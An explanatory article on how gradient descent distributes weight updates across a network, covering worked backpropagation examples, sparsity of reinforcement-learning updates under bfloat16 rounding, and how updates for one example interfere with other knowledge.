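# Gradient descent's network-wide weight updates and the case for targeted ones

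## What happens to a network's weights when it learns from one example?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or text coded as numbers, into an output, such as a label or a prediction of the next word. Its adjustable numbers, called weights (or parameters), determine what it computes. A large language model has billions of them. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them step by step in response to examples. Nearly all modern networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error on the current examples, then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the error.

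Gradient descent does not first select the weights relevant to what the network is learning. Some researchers now try to select those weights themselves and update only those. To judge whether this is an improvement, we need to understand what ordinary gradient descent does, which is easiest to see with a single example.

### From an input to a gradient

A network consists of units, or neurons, in successive layers. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by the weight on that connection, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed function, the activation function. The result, called the unit's activation, is an input to the next layer. (Most networks also add a constant, the bias, to each sum. Gradient descent updates biases in the same way as weights, and the example below leaves them out.) A common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves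 positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

The loss is a number that measures how far the output lies from the target. For a single numerical output, half the squared difference is a usual choice. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight, giving the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Gradient descent then applies one formula to every weight w, where L is the loss and η, the learning rate, is a small positive number that sets the length of the step:

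w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

One could find the slopes by nudging one weight at a time, running the network again and noting the change in the loss. *How the backpropagation algorithm works*, a chapter of the online textbook Neural Networks and Deep Learning, points out that a network with a million weights would then need a million and one runs for each example. Backpropagation, which became widely known through a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, finds all the slopes with one forward pass and one backward pass, which together take about as much computation as two forward passes.

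The backward pass computes an error signal δ for each unit, defined as the rate at which the loss changes when that unit's weighted sum changes. At the output, δ follows directly from the loss. For a unit j further back, the procedure takes the error signals of all the units k that j feeds, multiplies each by the connecting weight, adds them up, and multiplies the total by the slope σ′ of j's own activation function at its current sum z:

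δⱼ = σ′(zⱼ) · Σₖ wₖⱼ δₖ

Once the error signals are known, the gradient of any weight is a product of two numbers, the activation a that enters the weight and the error signal of the unit it leads to:

∂L/∂wₖⱼ = aⱼ · δₖ

A weight changes slowly if it carries a weak activation or leads into a unit with a small error signal. For a single pass through the connection, its gradient is exactly zero only when the activation or the error signal is zero.

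### Six weights worked by hand

In this example, a network has two inputs, two hidden ReLU units (A and B), and one output unit that sums its weighted inputs. The inputs are 1 and 2, and the target output is 1. Unit A's incoming weights are 0.5 and 0.25, and unit B's are −1 and 0.2. The output unit's weights are 2 for A and 1 for B.

On the forward pass, A's sum is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. B's sum is −1 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = −0.6, which ReLU turns into 0. The output is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2, and the loss is half of (2 − 1)², or 0.5.

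On the backward pass, the error signal at the output is 2 − 1 = 1. A's error signal is the output's error signal times the connecting weight times the slope of ReLU. That slope is 1 for a positive sum, so A's error signal is 1 × 2 × 1 = 2. B's sum is negative, where the slope is 0, so its error signal is 0. Each of the six gradients is the activation entering a weight times the error signal of the unit the weight leads to. The table also shows each weight's new value with a learning rate of 0.01, and the gradients GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, would have given.

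| Weight | Old value | Activation entering | Error signal | Gradient | New value | Gradient with GELU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to A | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.48 | 1.12 |
| Input 2 to A | 0.25 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.21 | 2.25 |
| Input 1 to B | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.04 |
| Input 2 to B | 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| A to output | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.99 | 0.44 |
| B to output | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.09 |

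Three of the six weights change. With the new values, the network's output for the same input falls from 2 to about 1.79, and the loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.31. B's incoming weights stay the same because its error signal is zero, and its outgoing weight stays the same because its activation is zero.

GELU curves smoothly where ReLU has a corner, and it outputs a small negative value when the sum is moderately negative. Its slope is exactly zero only at an isolated point. With GELU, B contributes a little to the output and receives a little of the error signal, so all six weights change, though the largest gradient is nearly sixty times the smallest.

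Gradient descent is uniform in the sense that it applies the same formula and learning rate to every weight, but the resulting changes vary in size, from 0.04 down to zero in the ReLU network. (Optimisers such as Adam, which most large models use, also rescale the step for each weight.) *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) describes the gradient as a system-wide property, because the current values of all the weights can affect the change to any one of them. If the weight from A to the output had been 1 instead of 2, the output would have matched the target, and no weight in the network would have changed.

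### Where the gradient is exactly zero

Inactive ReLU units are the most familiar source of exact zeros. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, considered it an advantage that rectifying units produce sparse representations "with true zeros". Maas, Hannun and Ng (2013), in *Rectifier Nonlinearities Improve Neural Network Acoustic Models*, saw a possible drawback in the same property, because a unit that never activates gets no gradient and so gradient descent can never bring it back. So they also trained speech-recognition networks with a "leaky" unit, which keeps a slope of 0.01 for negative sums. With four hidden layers, the word error rate was 23.6% for ordinary ReLU and 23.7% for the leaky version, so the zeros did no visible harm, at least on that task.

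In a trained transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, the great majority of units can be inactive. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) counted nonzero activations in T5-Base, a language model with ReLU units in its feed-forward layers (the layers that process each position in the text separately). At the start of training, about half the units were active for a given token (a word or piece of a word). By the end, about 3% were. Since an inactive unit blocks the gradient to its incoming and outgoing weights, one token then leaves some 97% of the feed-forward weights without any gradient. These counts depend on ReLU. Li and colleagues had to replace GELU with ReLU in their image model before they could count zeros there, which lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. According to *Polar Sparsity* (Shrestha, Settlemyer and colleagues, 2025),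 recent language models have moved to smoother functions such as SwiGLU, whose activations are denser. In those models, many of the gradients from a single token are tiny, but few are exactly zero.

Another source is the input embedding, a table with one row of weights for each token in a language model's vocabulary. Looking up a row is equivalent to feeding the network a 1 for the token that is present and a 0 for every other token. The activation entering the other rows is therefore 0, so their gradient is also 0 by the product formula. Some models use the same table again at the output to score every possible next token, and this second use gives the absent tokens' rows a gradient.

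In a mixture-of-experts model, many weights get zero gradient from each token by design. Each mixture-of-experts layer has many parallel feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of one, and a small router scores them for each token. The router keeps only the few highest-scoring experts and, in the usual arrangement described in *GaP-MoE* (2026), sets the scores of the others to zero. Those other experts don't affect the loss, so their weights get no gradient from that token. The router's own weights can be an exception, depending on the training method. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) contrasts the conventional method, which passes gradients only through the selected experts, with one that ignores the selection during the backward pass, so that the routing weights of all experts get a gradient.

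### How a batch fills the gaps

Networks usually learn from a batch of examples at a time, not from just one. Gradient descent computes a gradient for each example in the batch, averages these gradients, and updates the weights once. A weight stays the same only if its gradient is zero for every example in the batch or if its gradients happen to cancel out.

Suppose we add a second example to the six-weight network's batch, with inputs −1 and 1 and target 0.2. A's sum is −0.25 and B's is 1.2, so A is off and B is on. The output is 1.2, the error signal is 1, and the gradients are −1 and 1 for B's incoming weights, 1.2 for its outgoing weight, and 0 for all three of A's weights. Averaging these with the earlier example's gradients gives 1 and 2 for the weights into A, −0.5 and 0.5 for those into B, and 0.5 and 0.6 for the two output weights. The update therefore changes all six weights, although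 either example alone would change only three.

The same thing happens in large networks if different inputs activate different units, and measurements suggest that they do. In the last hidden layer of their four-layer speech network, Maas and colleagues found that a unit was active for 11% of inputs on average, with little variation between units. They trained with batches of 256, so a typical unit would be active for about 28 examples in each batch. Li and colleagues ran 800 texts of 512 tokens through T5. In its first feed-forward layer, about 93.5% of the units were active for less than 10% of tokens, but 99% were active for more than 1%, and every unit was active at least once. For a language model, a single training text is already a batch of several hundred tokens. If tokens were independent, a unit active 1% of the time would have less than a 1% chance of staying off through all 512.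 The true chance is higher because tokens in the same text resemble one another.

The gaps fill unevenly as the batch grows. *SVDP* (2026), a paper on speeding up language models, notes that the number of active units grows more slowly than the batch, because a few units are active very often and the rest rarely. Shrestha and colleagues measured how many units at least one member of the batch activates in the 66-billion-parameter model OPT-66b. This number grew steadily with the batch in the deeper layers but stayed small in the early layers even for large batches, since an average token activates under 1% of the units there. They took these measurements while the model was generating text, when each sequence in the batch supplies one token at a time. Training batches usually hold far more tokens and should leave fewer gaps, though this is an inference from their figures that they did not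 test.

Developers usually fill the gaps for experts by adding a term to the loss that rewards using them evenly. Without it, routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts and leave the others undertrained, as *RouterInterp* (2026) explains. With it, every expert is likely to get some tokens from a large batch. The gaps last longest in the embedding table, because a rare token may not appear for many batches in a row.

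### Choosing the weights that change

A dense update changes most of a network's weights, and a sparse update changes only a small share of them. The sparsity described so far is incidental, since a weight stays the same because its unit happened to be off or its expert was not selected. Whether deliberately choosing which weights to change could work better depends partly on how networks store what they have learned. Most of the vocabulary for discussing that storage comes from interpretability, the study of networks' inner workings.

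A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, for instance that a text is in French or that a bracket is still open. The network usually represents a feature as a direction in its activations, meaning a characteristic pattern across many units, rather than as the activity of a single unit.

A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as copying a name from earlier in a sentence. If a behaviour has a compact circuit, one might change the behaviour at that specific place in the network.

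In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons. The features have to share neurons and weights, so a weight that matters for one feature probably matters for others too. This is the main reason to doubt that a lesson has its own set of weights.

Most work on choosing which weights to update starts with an existing model and trains it further. Supervised fine-tuning does this with example answers, and the loss is higher when the model assigns them lower probability. Developers use it to teach a general model a format, a subject or a way of responding.

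Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs. A person, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Backpropagation still computes the gradients that change the weights, but the loss is based on the scores.

A targeted update selects which weights should change and changes only those. The simplest way to do this is with a mask, a list of factors, often 0 or 1, that multiply the gradient before the step. *Constructive Circuit Amplification* (2025), a typical example, looks for the components of a language model that promote the right token at the point where a piece of mathematical reasoning goes wrong, then runs 50 steps of gradient descent on only those components.

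In the six-weight network, a mask that freezes both output weights lets only the two weights into A change. After one step on the original example, the loss is 0.32, only slightly higher than the 0.31 from the ordinary update, which also changes a third weight. The mask may not help at all. If it does, the benefit is in the network's answers to other inputs, which an update for one example can disturb. The gradient for that example contains no information about those answers.

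## Why does the rule change so many weights, and how many really move?

In the six-weight network, changing two weights lowered the loss almost as much as changing three. Usually, many different sets of weight changes would lower the loss on a single example by the same amount, and some of them involve only one weight. Gradient descent still changes every weight with a nonzero slope because of how it measures the size of a step.

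### Three ways to measure a step

Take a network with three weights and a gradient of (3, 1, 0.1). For small changes, the loss changes by roughly each weight's slope times that weight's change, added up over the weights. To lower the loss by 1 on this first-order estimate, one could change the first weight by −1/3, the second by −1 or the third by −10, or combine smaller changes to all three. The slopes hold only near the current weights, so it makes sense to take the smallest step that does the job. The table shows the smallest step by three different measures of size. (Euclidean length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.)

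| Measure to minimise | Resulting step | Euclidean length | Sum of absolute changes | Largest single change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length | (−0.300, −0.100, −0.010) | 0.316 | 0.410 | 0.300 |
| Sum of absolute changes | (−0.333, 0, 0) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Largest single change | (−0.244, −0.244, −0.244) | 0.422 | 0.732 | 0.244 |

Minimising the Euclidean length gives a step proportional to the gradient, which is gradient descent. The length depends on the sum of the squared changes, so a change a tenth as large adds only a hundredth as much to that sum. The shortest step therefore changes every weight that has a nonzero slope, even if only slightly.

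If we minimise the sum of absolute changes instead, a given amount of change adds the same to the sum whichever weight it is made to, so all of it goes to the weight with the steepest slope. This is the greedy form of coordinate descent. It changes one weight per step, but finding that weight still requires the full gradient, so the method doesn't reduce the backpropagation needed for each step.

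Minimising the largest single change gives sign descent. Once one weight has moved by 0.244, the others can move just as far without increasing the largest change, so they all do. The slopes determine only whether each weight goes up or down.

Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, treat such rules as cases of one problem, called steepest descent. For a gradient g, the step Δw is the one that minimises

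g · Δw + (λ/2) ‖Δw‖²

The first term is the first-order change in the loss. The second penalizes the size of the step, where ‖Δw‖ is the chosen norm, or measure of size, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They prove that the norm determines the direction of the step and that λ affects only its length.

The three rules reduce the loss about equally on the six-weight network's original example. The ordinary update brought the loss to 0.31. Lowering only the weight from input 2 to A, from 0.25 to about 0.20, gives the same loss, as does lowering all three of A's weights by 0.03 each. So getting this reduction on this example doesn't require changing many weights.

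### Why Adam and Muon spread the change more evenly

Adam behaves more like sign descent than like gradient descent. It keeps two running averages for each weight, m for the gradient and v for the squared gradient, and applies this update (leaving out some small corrections):

w ← w − η · m/√v

If we switch the averaging off, m is the current gradient and √v is its absolute value, so their ratio is 1 or −1 and every weight with a nonzero slope moves by exactly η. Bernstein and Newhouse point out that this is by design, since Adam built on RMSprop, an earlier method whose inventors described it as a version of using only the gradient's sign.

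With averaging on, a weight whose gradient is always 3 and a weight whose gradient is always 0.1 still both move by η per step. A weight moves less if its gradient keeps changing sign, because positive and negative gradients cancel in m but their squares add up in v. A weight can also briefly move by more than η per step. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) built an extreme case where 100,000 near-zero gradients were followed by a run of large ones, and the step peaked at 6.57 times η. They expect steps to stay around η or below in ordinary training, though they did not measure this.

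This makes Adam's updates more even than those of plain gradient descent. In the GELU version of the six-weight network, the largest gradient was nearly sixty times the smallest, but Adam's first step would change all six weights by almost the same amount. Under Adam, even a weight whose gradient is exactly zero on the current batch usually keeps moving for several steps, because m still contains its earlier gradients.

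Measuring a step by its largest single change ignores how a network's weights are grouped into layers. Bernstein and Newhouse suspect that this measure has little to do with why sign-like methods work. They show that sign descent is also steepest descent under a norm that treats each layer's weights as a matrix. They suggest that the resulting layer-by-layer scaling may be a major reason Adam outperforms plain gradient descent on language models.

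Muon, a newer optimiser, fits the same scheme with a different norm. Any change to a layer's weight matrix breaks down into components, each of which detects one pattern in the layer's input and adds one pattern to its output. A component's strength is its singular value, and the spectral norm is the largest singular value. Bernstein and Newhouse show that steepest descent under the spectral norm keeps the gradient's components but makes them all equally strong. They derive this for Shampoo, an older optimiser, with its accumulation of past gradients switched off. Muon averages recent gradients and then approximates the same operation.

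For a single token, a layer's gradient has only one component, because it consists of the products of one set of activations and one set of error signals. Equalising the components then changes only the length of the step in that layer. The gradient for a batch has many components, and equalising gives the smallest the same size in the update as the largest. Gao and Gao (2026) report in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* that, in practice, the changes to individual weights are also nearly uniform in size.

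### What a large slope means

A large slope means that the loss on this example is sensitive to the weight, and the gradient identifies relevant weights only in this sense. It doesn't show that the weight caused the error. The weight may also be a bad place to store the correction, because other inputs may depend on it.

Suppose the weight from A to the output in the six-weight network was originally 1, which gives the right answer, and someone changed it to 2. The error comes entirely from that weight, but its gradient is only 1, while the two unchanged weights into A have gradients of 2 and 4. Gradient descent therefore changes both of them more than it changes the weight that caused the error.

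The gradients also depend on how the network's scale is divided between layers. If we multiply A's incoming weights by 4 and divide its outgoing weight by 4, the network computes exactly the same output for every input. But the gradients of A's three weights go from 2, 4 and 1 to 0.5, 1 and 4, so the outgoing weight now has the largest gradient instead of the smallest. Any method that selects weights by gradient size would choose differently in the two versions.

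### How many weights help at each step

*LCA* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2019) introduced loss change allocation, a way to check after the fact whether each weight moved in a useful direction. For each training step, the method multiplies a weight's movement by the average slope of the loss along that step, using the loss on the whole training set rather than on the current batch. A weight that moves by −0.01 where the average slope is 2 gets an allocation of −0.02. The negative sign means that the movement helped reduce the loss, while a positive allocation would mean that it hurt. The allocations of all the weights add up to the total change in the loss.

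If a network were trained by plain gradient descent on the whole training set, with very small steps, every weight that moved would help lower the loss. Lan and colleagues instead studied ordinary training. They trained four networks on small image-recognition tasks, using both Adam and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on random batches. Excluding weights that had no effect, only 50% to 58% of weights helped at each step on average. The share was 50.7% in a 20-layer network trained by SGD to classify small photographs.

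They list three reasons why a weight might move the wrong way. The batch may not be representative of the training set, the optimiser may still be following earlier gradients (momentum), or the step may be too long for a curved loss. Momentum can't be the whole explanation, because in the network they trained both with and without it, the share of weights that helped was lower without it (53.7% against 57.8%).

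Most weights helped in about half of the steps and hurt in the other half, and no fixed group of weights did the learning. In the 20-layer network, the average weight reversed direction every 6.7 steps. Learning at any moment came from slightly more help than harm. A few large contributions accounted for more of the learning than they would have if contributions had followed a bell curve.

Dropping the half of the update that raises the training loss requires knowing which half that is. This takes the gradient over the whole training set, and anyone who has that gradient can simply follow it. Freezing whole layers gave mixed results. In the 20-layer network, changes to the first and last layers raised the loss on balance over the whole of training. Freezing the first layer brought no overall improvement, because the other layers then reduced the loss less, but freezing the last layer led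 to a lower training loss.

### Sparse updates in reinforcement learning

Language models seemed to be an exception to this spreading. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights had the same values. Nobody had frozen any weights or used a method meant to produce sparse updates.

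Their comparison covered ten models and seven algorithms. Some, such as PPO and GRPO, score answers the model has just written. Others, such as DPO, train on fixed pairs of a better and a worse answer, and many researchers would not call them reinforcement learning in the strict sense. After more than 8,000 steps of GRPO, 86% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights were unchanged. After supervised fine-tuning, only 6% to 15% of the weights were unchanged.

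The changed weights were not in any particular part of the network. Nearly all weight matrices had similar shares of them, except for the small normalisation layers, which hardly changed at all. The changes to each matrix also had almost full rank, 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum on average. (The rank is the number of independent components in the change.)

To some extent, different runs changed the same weights. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated a DPO run with another random seed, about 60.5% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, against 36.7% by chance. When they varied the seed, the data and the algorithm together, the overlap was 59.1% in one direction and 33.2% in the other, against 23.0% and 12.9% by chance. This seems to support the idea of a stable subnetwork that reinforcement learning uses. (Whether training only those weights works as well is a separate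 question, which belongs with other ways of choosing weights.)

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on text to which the model already assigns high probability, such as its own answers. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. If they are right, the familiarity of the text matters more than whether the method is reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. However, they relied partly on published models, so other training settings may also have differed.

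All of these figures depend on what counts as a change. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. An appendix to their paper gives the share of unchanged weights at stricter tolerances as well:

| Model and algorithm | Unchanged at tolerance 0.00001 | Unchanged at tolerance 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Math 7B, GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Tulu 3 8B, DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
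| Tulu 3 70B, DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Eurus 7B, KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B, PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| Mistral ORPO alpha, ORPO | 53.2% | 50.4% |

The tolerance hardly matters for some models, but for the PPO model it hid more than half of the changes. Nearly half of the last model's weights changed even at the looser tolerance, which puts it outside the headline range. At the strictest setting, at least half of the weights in every model listed here still have exactly their starting values.

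### How rounding hides small steps

Computers store numbers with limited precision, and most language models use a format called bfloat16, which uses 16 bits per number. Between 1/64 and 1/32 (about 0.016 and 0.031), it has 128 values spaced 1/8192, or about 0.00012, apart. A weight near 0.02 has to move by more than half that distance, 0.000061, before it rounds to the next value. With steps of 0.000001, this takes about 61 steps in the same direction.

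The spacing between bfloat16 values grows with their size, so larger weights need larger updates to change. An update must be about 0.2% to 0.4% of the weight's size to change the stored value. A single step of 0.000001 would change a weight near 0.0002.

If the weights were stored only in bfloat16, steps below the threshold would be lost to rounding and never add up. Training systems therefore usually keep a master copy in float32, a 32-bit format whose values near 0.02 are only about 0.000000002 apart. Small steps add up in this copy, which the system rounds to bfloat16 whenever it runs the model. The published model is typically a bfloat16 copy too.

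In reinforcement learning, most weight updates are usually too small to show up in bfloat16, because learning rates are commonly around 0.000001 to 0.000003 and Adam moves most weights by roughly the learning rate or less at each step. Supervised fine-tuning typically uses higher learning rates, which could partly explain why it changes more of the weights.

Miahi and Belilovsky trained five models from three families on mathematics problems with GRPO. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient, yet about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value. Simple arithmetic explains most of the unchanged values. At their learning rate of 0.000003, the size of the weights alone is enough to predict that 95% to 98% of them will keep the same value after one step.

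Other measurements agree. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports that only 1.27% of the Qwen3-8B weights that changed in float32 during one step also changed in bfloat16. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes an update that changes nearly every weight in float32 but leaves about 99% of them the same in bfloat16. On Qwen3-1.7B, Gao and Gao found that 0.4% to 0.5% of the bfloat16 weights changed per step.

The choice of optimiser affects these counts, as the different norms would suggest. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) found that SGD changes far fewer stored weights than AdamW, the common variant of Adam. It conjectures that Adam enlarges small updates that rounding would otherwise remove. According to Gao and Gao, Muon's nearly uniform changes are so small at a learning rate of 0.000001 that almost none cross a rounding threshold.

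These counts compare one step with the next, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues compared the beginning and end of training. Over many steps, more weights cross a threshold. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) recounted the changes over whole training runs, using a test equivalent to checking whether the stored bfloat16 values are identical. A fixed tolerance of 0.00001 can miss real changes in very small weights. For example, it would treat a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 as unchanged, although the change is about 134 times the spacing between bfloat16 values near 0.000001.

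In their recount, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning 0.6% to 18.8%. Reinforcement learning still left more weights unchanged, but its range is much wider than in the earlier count. The lowest figures for reinforcement learning came from two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had gone through long training on a mixture of subjects. More than 60% of the weights changed in both.

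Zhu and colleagues also raised the learning rate so that more steps would exceed the rounding threshold, and most of the sparsity disappeared. Both their paper and Miahi and Belilovsky's cite work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which the sparsity largely disappeared when the weights were in float32. These results rule out the explanation that most weights received no gradient, which is how Mukherjee and colleagues had interpreted the roughly 70% of weights that didn't change in one of their runs.

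### Is there still a pattern in where the changes fall?

Zhu and colleagues think that a pretrained model's structure steers reinforcement learning towards certain weights, and that rounding only hides the smaller changes elsewhere. They compared five runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one block of the network, of the weights that changed in at least one of a pair of runs, 55% to 60% changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. The changes formed stripes along the rows or columns of the weight matrices.

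The changes also avoided what they call principal weights, the largest entries in a simplified version of each matrix that keeps only its strongest components. In another experiment, they rotated or rearranged parts of two layers without changing the model's output. The overlap between runs fell to chance in those layers but stayed high in the others. They take this as evidence that the structure of the pretrained model causes the pattern.

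However, rounding could produce much of the same pattern. All runs from one model start with the same small weights, and small weights change most readily in bfloat16. Zhu and colleagues found that small weights changed more often than chance would predict. Principal weights are often large, so rounding is more likely to hide their changes. Rotating a layer alters the sizes of its individual weights, and rearranging it moves the small ones to new positions. This experiment therefore does not separate the two explanations either. A better test would compare where the float32 changes are largest before rounding.

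The high rank of the updates is also weak evidence about how complex the underlying change was. Even if the float32 change to a matrix had low rank, rounding would erase most of its entries and leave the rest scattered across the matrix, and such a scattered pattern generally has close to full rank.

### Do the hidden changes matter?

In a test by Gao and Gao, almost all of the improvement from training came from float32 weight changes too small to appear in the sparse bfloat16 difference. They used 64 knights-and-knaves problems, logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. After one training step at a learning rate of 0.000001, a model running in float32 went from 17% to 84% correct. The model running on the rounded bfloat16 copy stayed at 19% through three steps.

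They estimate that in longer runs the rounded copy lagged 50 to 150 steps behind the float32 weights. To remove the lag, they replaced ordinary rounding with random rounding. A weight a quarter of the way from one bfloat16 value to the next now rounds up a quarter of the time, so small changes take effect on average. They also computed the training loss on the same rounded copy that generated the answers. In 25 paired runs on models of up to 4 billion parameters, this method was ahead in 18, about even in 6 and behind in 1, with an average gain of 6.1 percentage points.

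But the hidden changes can also lower performance. With ordinary rounding, the float32 weights sometimes scored 12 to 50 points lower than their bfloat16 copy. The model generates its answers and computes its gradients with the rounded copy, so the float32 weights can drift for many steps without being tested. According to Zhu and colleagues, Shenfeld and colleagues' switch to float32 made the updates dense without improving task performance.

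## What does an update for one example do to everything else the network knows?

Training a network on one example also changes its answers to other inputs, because different inputs use many of the same weights. If one of those answers was already right, the change makes it worse, which researchers call interference. If the answer had the same fault as the network's answer to the training example, the change improves it, which is called generalisation. The same formula gives the approximate size of the change in both cases.

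### How far an update spreads

Consider a network with a single numerical output f. In one step of gradient descent on the input x, each weight changes by minus the learning rate times its gradient. By the chain rule, that gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to the output, ∂L/∂f(x), times the slope of the output with respect to the weight. If ∇f(x) stands for the full list of the output's slopes, one per weight, the whole update is

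Δw = −η · ∂L/∂f(x) · ∇f(x)

The output for another input x′ has its own list of slopes, ∇f(x′). For a small step, this output changes by each weight's change times the matching slope, added up over all the weights:

Δf(x′) ≈ −η · (∇f(x′) · ∇f(x)) · ∂L/∂f(x)

The part in brackets is an inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. It is large if the two outputs depend on the same weights in the same direction, and zero if no weight matters to both. If it is negative, lowering one output raises the other. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler named this quantity in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are, and under this one, two inputs are similar if their outputs respond to the weights in similar ways.

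In the six-weight network, the first example used only unit A and the second only unit B. The inner product of their gradients is therefore zero, and a step on the first leaves the output for the second at exactly 1.2. With GELU instead of ReLU, every weight would affect both outputs at least slightly, and the second output would move about 5% as far as the first.

The kernel depends on the current weights, so it changes as a network trains. Jacot and colleagues proved that it stays constant in the limit of infinitely wide layers. In that limit, each hidden unit's activation barely changes during training, but the small changes together have a significant effect. Real networks have finite width, but *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), a study of forgetting in models that handle both images and text, cites evidence that one example's relative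 influence on others stays roughly stable during a language model's fine-tuning.

A language model has many outputs, one score for each possible next token, which it converts into probabilities. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derives the formula for this case:

Δ log p(x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x)

G is the gap between the probabilities the model gave for x and the target. K is the kernel, now a matrix with an entry for every pair of tokens. The term A reflects that probabilities must add up to 1, so raising every token's score by the same amount doesn't change the probabilities. The error in the approximation shrinks with the square of the learning rate. Ren argues that it is negligible for a single step, though it may matter over a long training run.

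This work grew partly out of *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025), which illustrates the formula with handwritten digits. Training on an image of a 4 also makes the network more likely to label a 9 as a 4, because the two look alike. For the same reason, it should help the network recognize other images of a 4.

### Two inputs that share a weight

A simple example is a linear model with three weights, whose output is the sum of each input times its weight. The slope of the output with respect to each weight is then that weight's input. Let x be (1, 1, 0) and x′ be (0, 1, 1), so x uses the first two weights, x′ uses the last two, and both use the second. Suppose the output for x is too high by 1 and the learning rate is 0.1.

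The inner product of x with itself is 2, so the output for x falls by 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.2. The inner product of x′ and x is 1, so the output for x′ falls by 0.1. The table compares this update with three alternatives.

| Update | Changes to the three weights | Change in output for x | Change in output for x′ | Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step | −0.1, −0.1, 0 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.141 |
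| Shared weight frozen | −0.1, 0, 0 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.100 |
| Shared weight frozen, learning rate doubled | −0.2, 0, 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.200 |
| Shortest step that lowers x by 0.2 and leaves x′ alone | −0.133, −0.067, 0.067 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.163 |

Freezing the shared weight removes the effect on x′ but halves the correction on x. Doubling the learning rate restores the correction but makes the step longer. The update in the last row avoids the side effect with a shorter step, and it changes all three weights, one more than the ordinary update. The third weight rises to make up for the fall in the second. Protecting other answers can therefore mean changing more weights, in a coordinated way, rather than fewer.

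Whether x′ needs protection depends on its target. The fall of 0.1 in its output is damage if the output was right, but progress made without any extra work if the output was also too high by 1. A rule that uses only x cannot distinguish these cases.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Repeated interference can wipe out earlier learning, a problem called catastrophic forgetting or catastrophic interference. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989. They trained a small network on 17 addition problems involving the number one until it answered them all correctly, then trained it on 17 problems involving the number two. After a single learning trial on the new problems, it no longer answered the old ones correctly. Its answers got much worse even for 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets.

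McCloskey and Cohen tried using more hidden units, changing the learning rate and freezing some of the connections, but nothing helped enough. In a second experiment, with lists of paired items, the network learned both lists when trained on them together. It lost the first list only when it was trained on the second afterwards. Shared weights were thus a problem only because the network was no longer training on the old examples, which would have corrected the damage.

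The three-weight model shows that mixing works because ordinary gradient descent, given both examples, finds the compensating update by itself. If the model starts out correct on x′ and every batch contains both inputs, the first step introduces an error on x′ and the following steps correct it. Training ends with weight changes of −0.67, −0.33 and 0.33, in the same proportions as the last row of the table.

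Someone who fine-tunes a large language model often can't repeat the original training data, because it is unavailable or too large. Some methods instead protect the weights that seem to matter for earlier tasks.

### What predicts forgetting in language models?

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much models forget under supervised fine-tuning and under reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion weights, on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools. They also trained a robot-control model with 7 billion weights to pick up a can. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on benchmarks of unrelated abilities, including common sense, general knowledge and programming.

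In a comparison of dozens of models trained with different settings, those trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their earlier abilities. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning that did equally well on the new task lost much more, especially in mathematics, where even a small gain on the new task came with a sharp drop on other tasks.

The sparsity of reinforcement-learning updates can't explain the difference, because the float32 runs by Shenfeld and colleagues had dense updates and performed identically.

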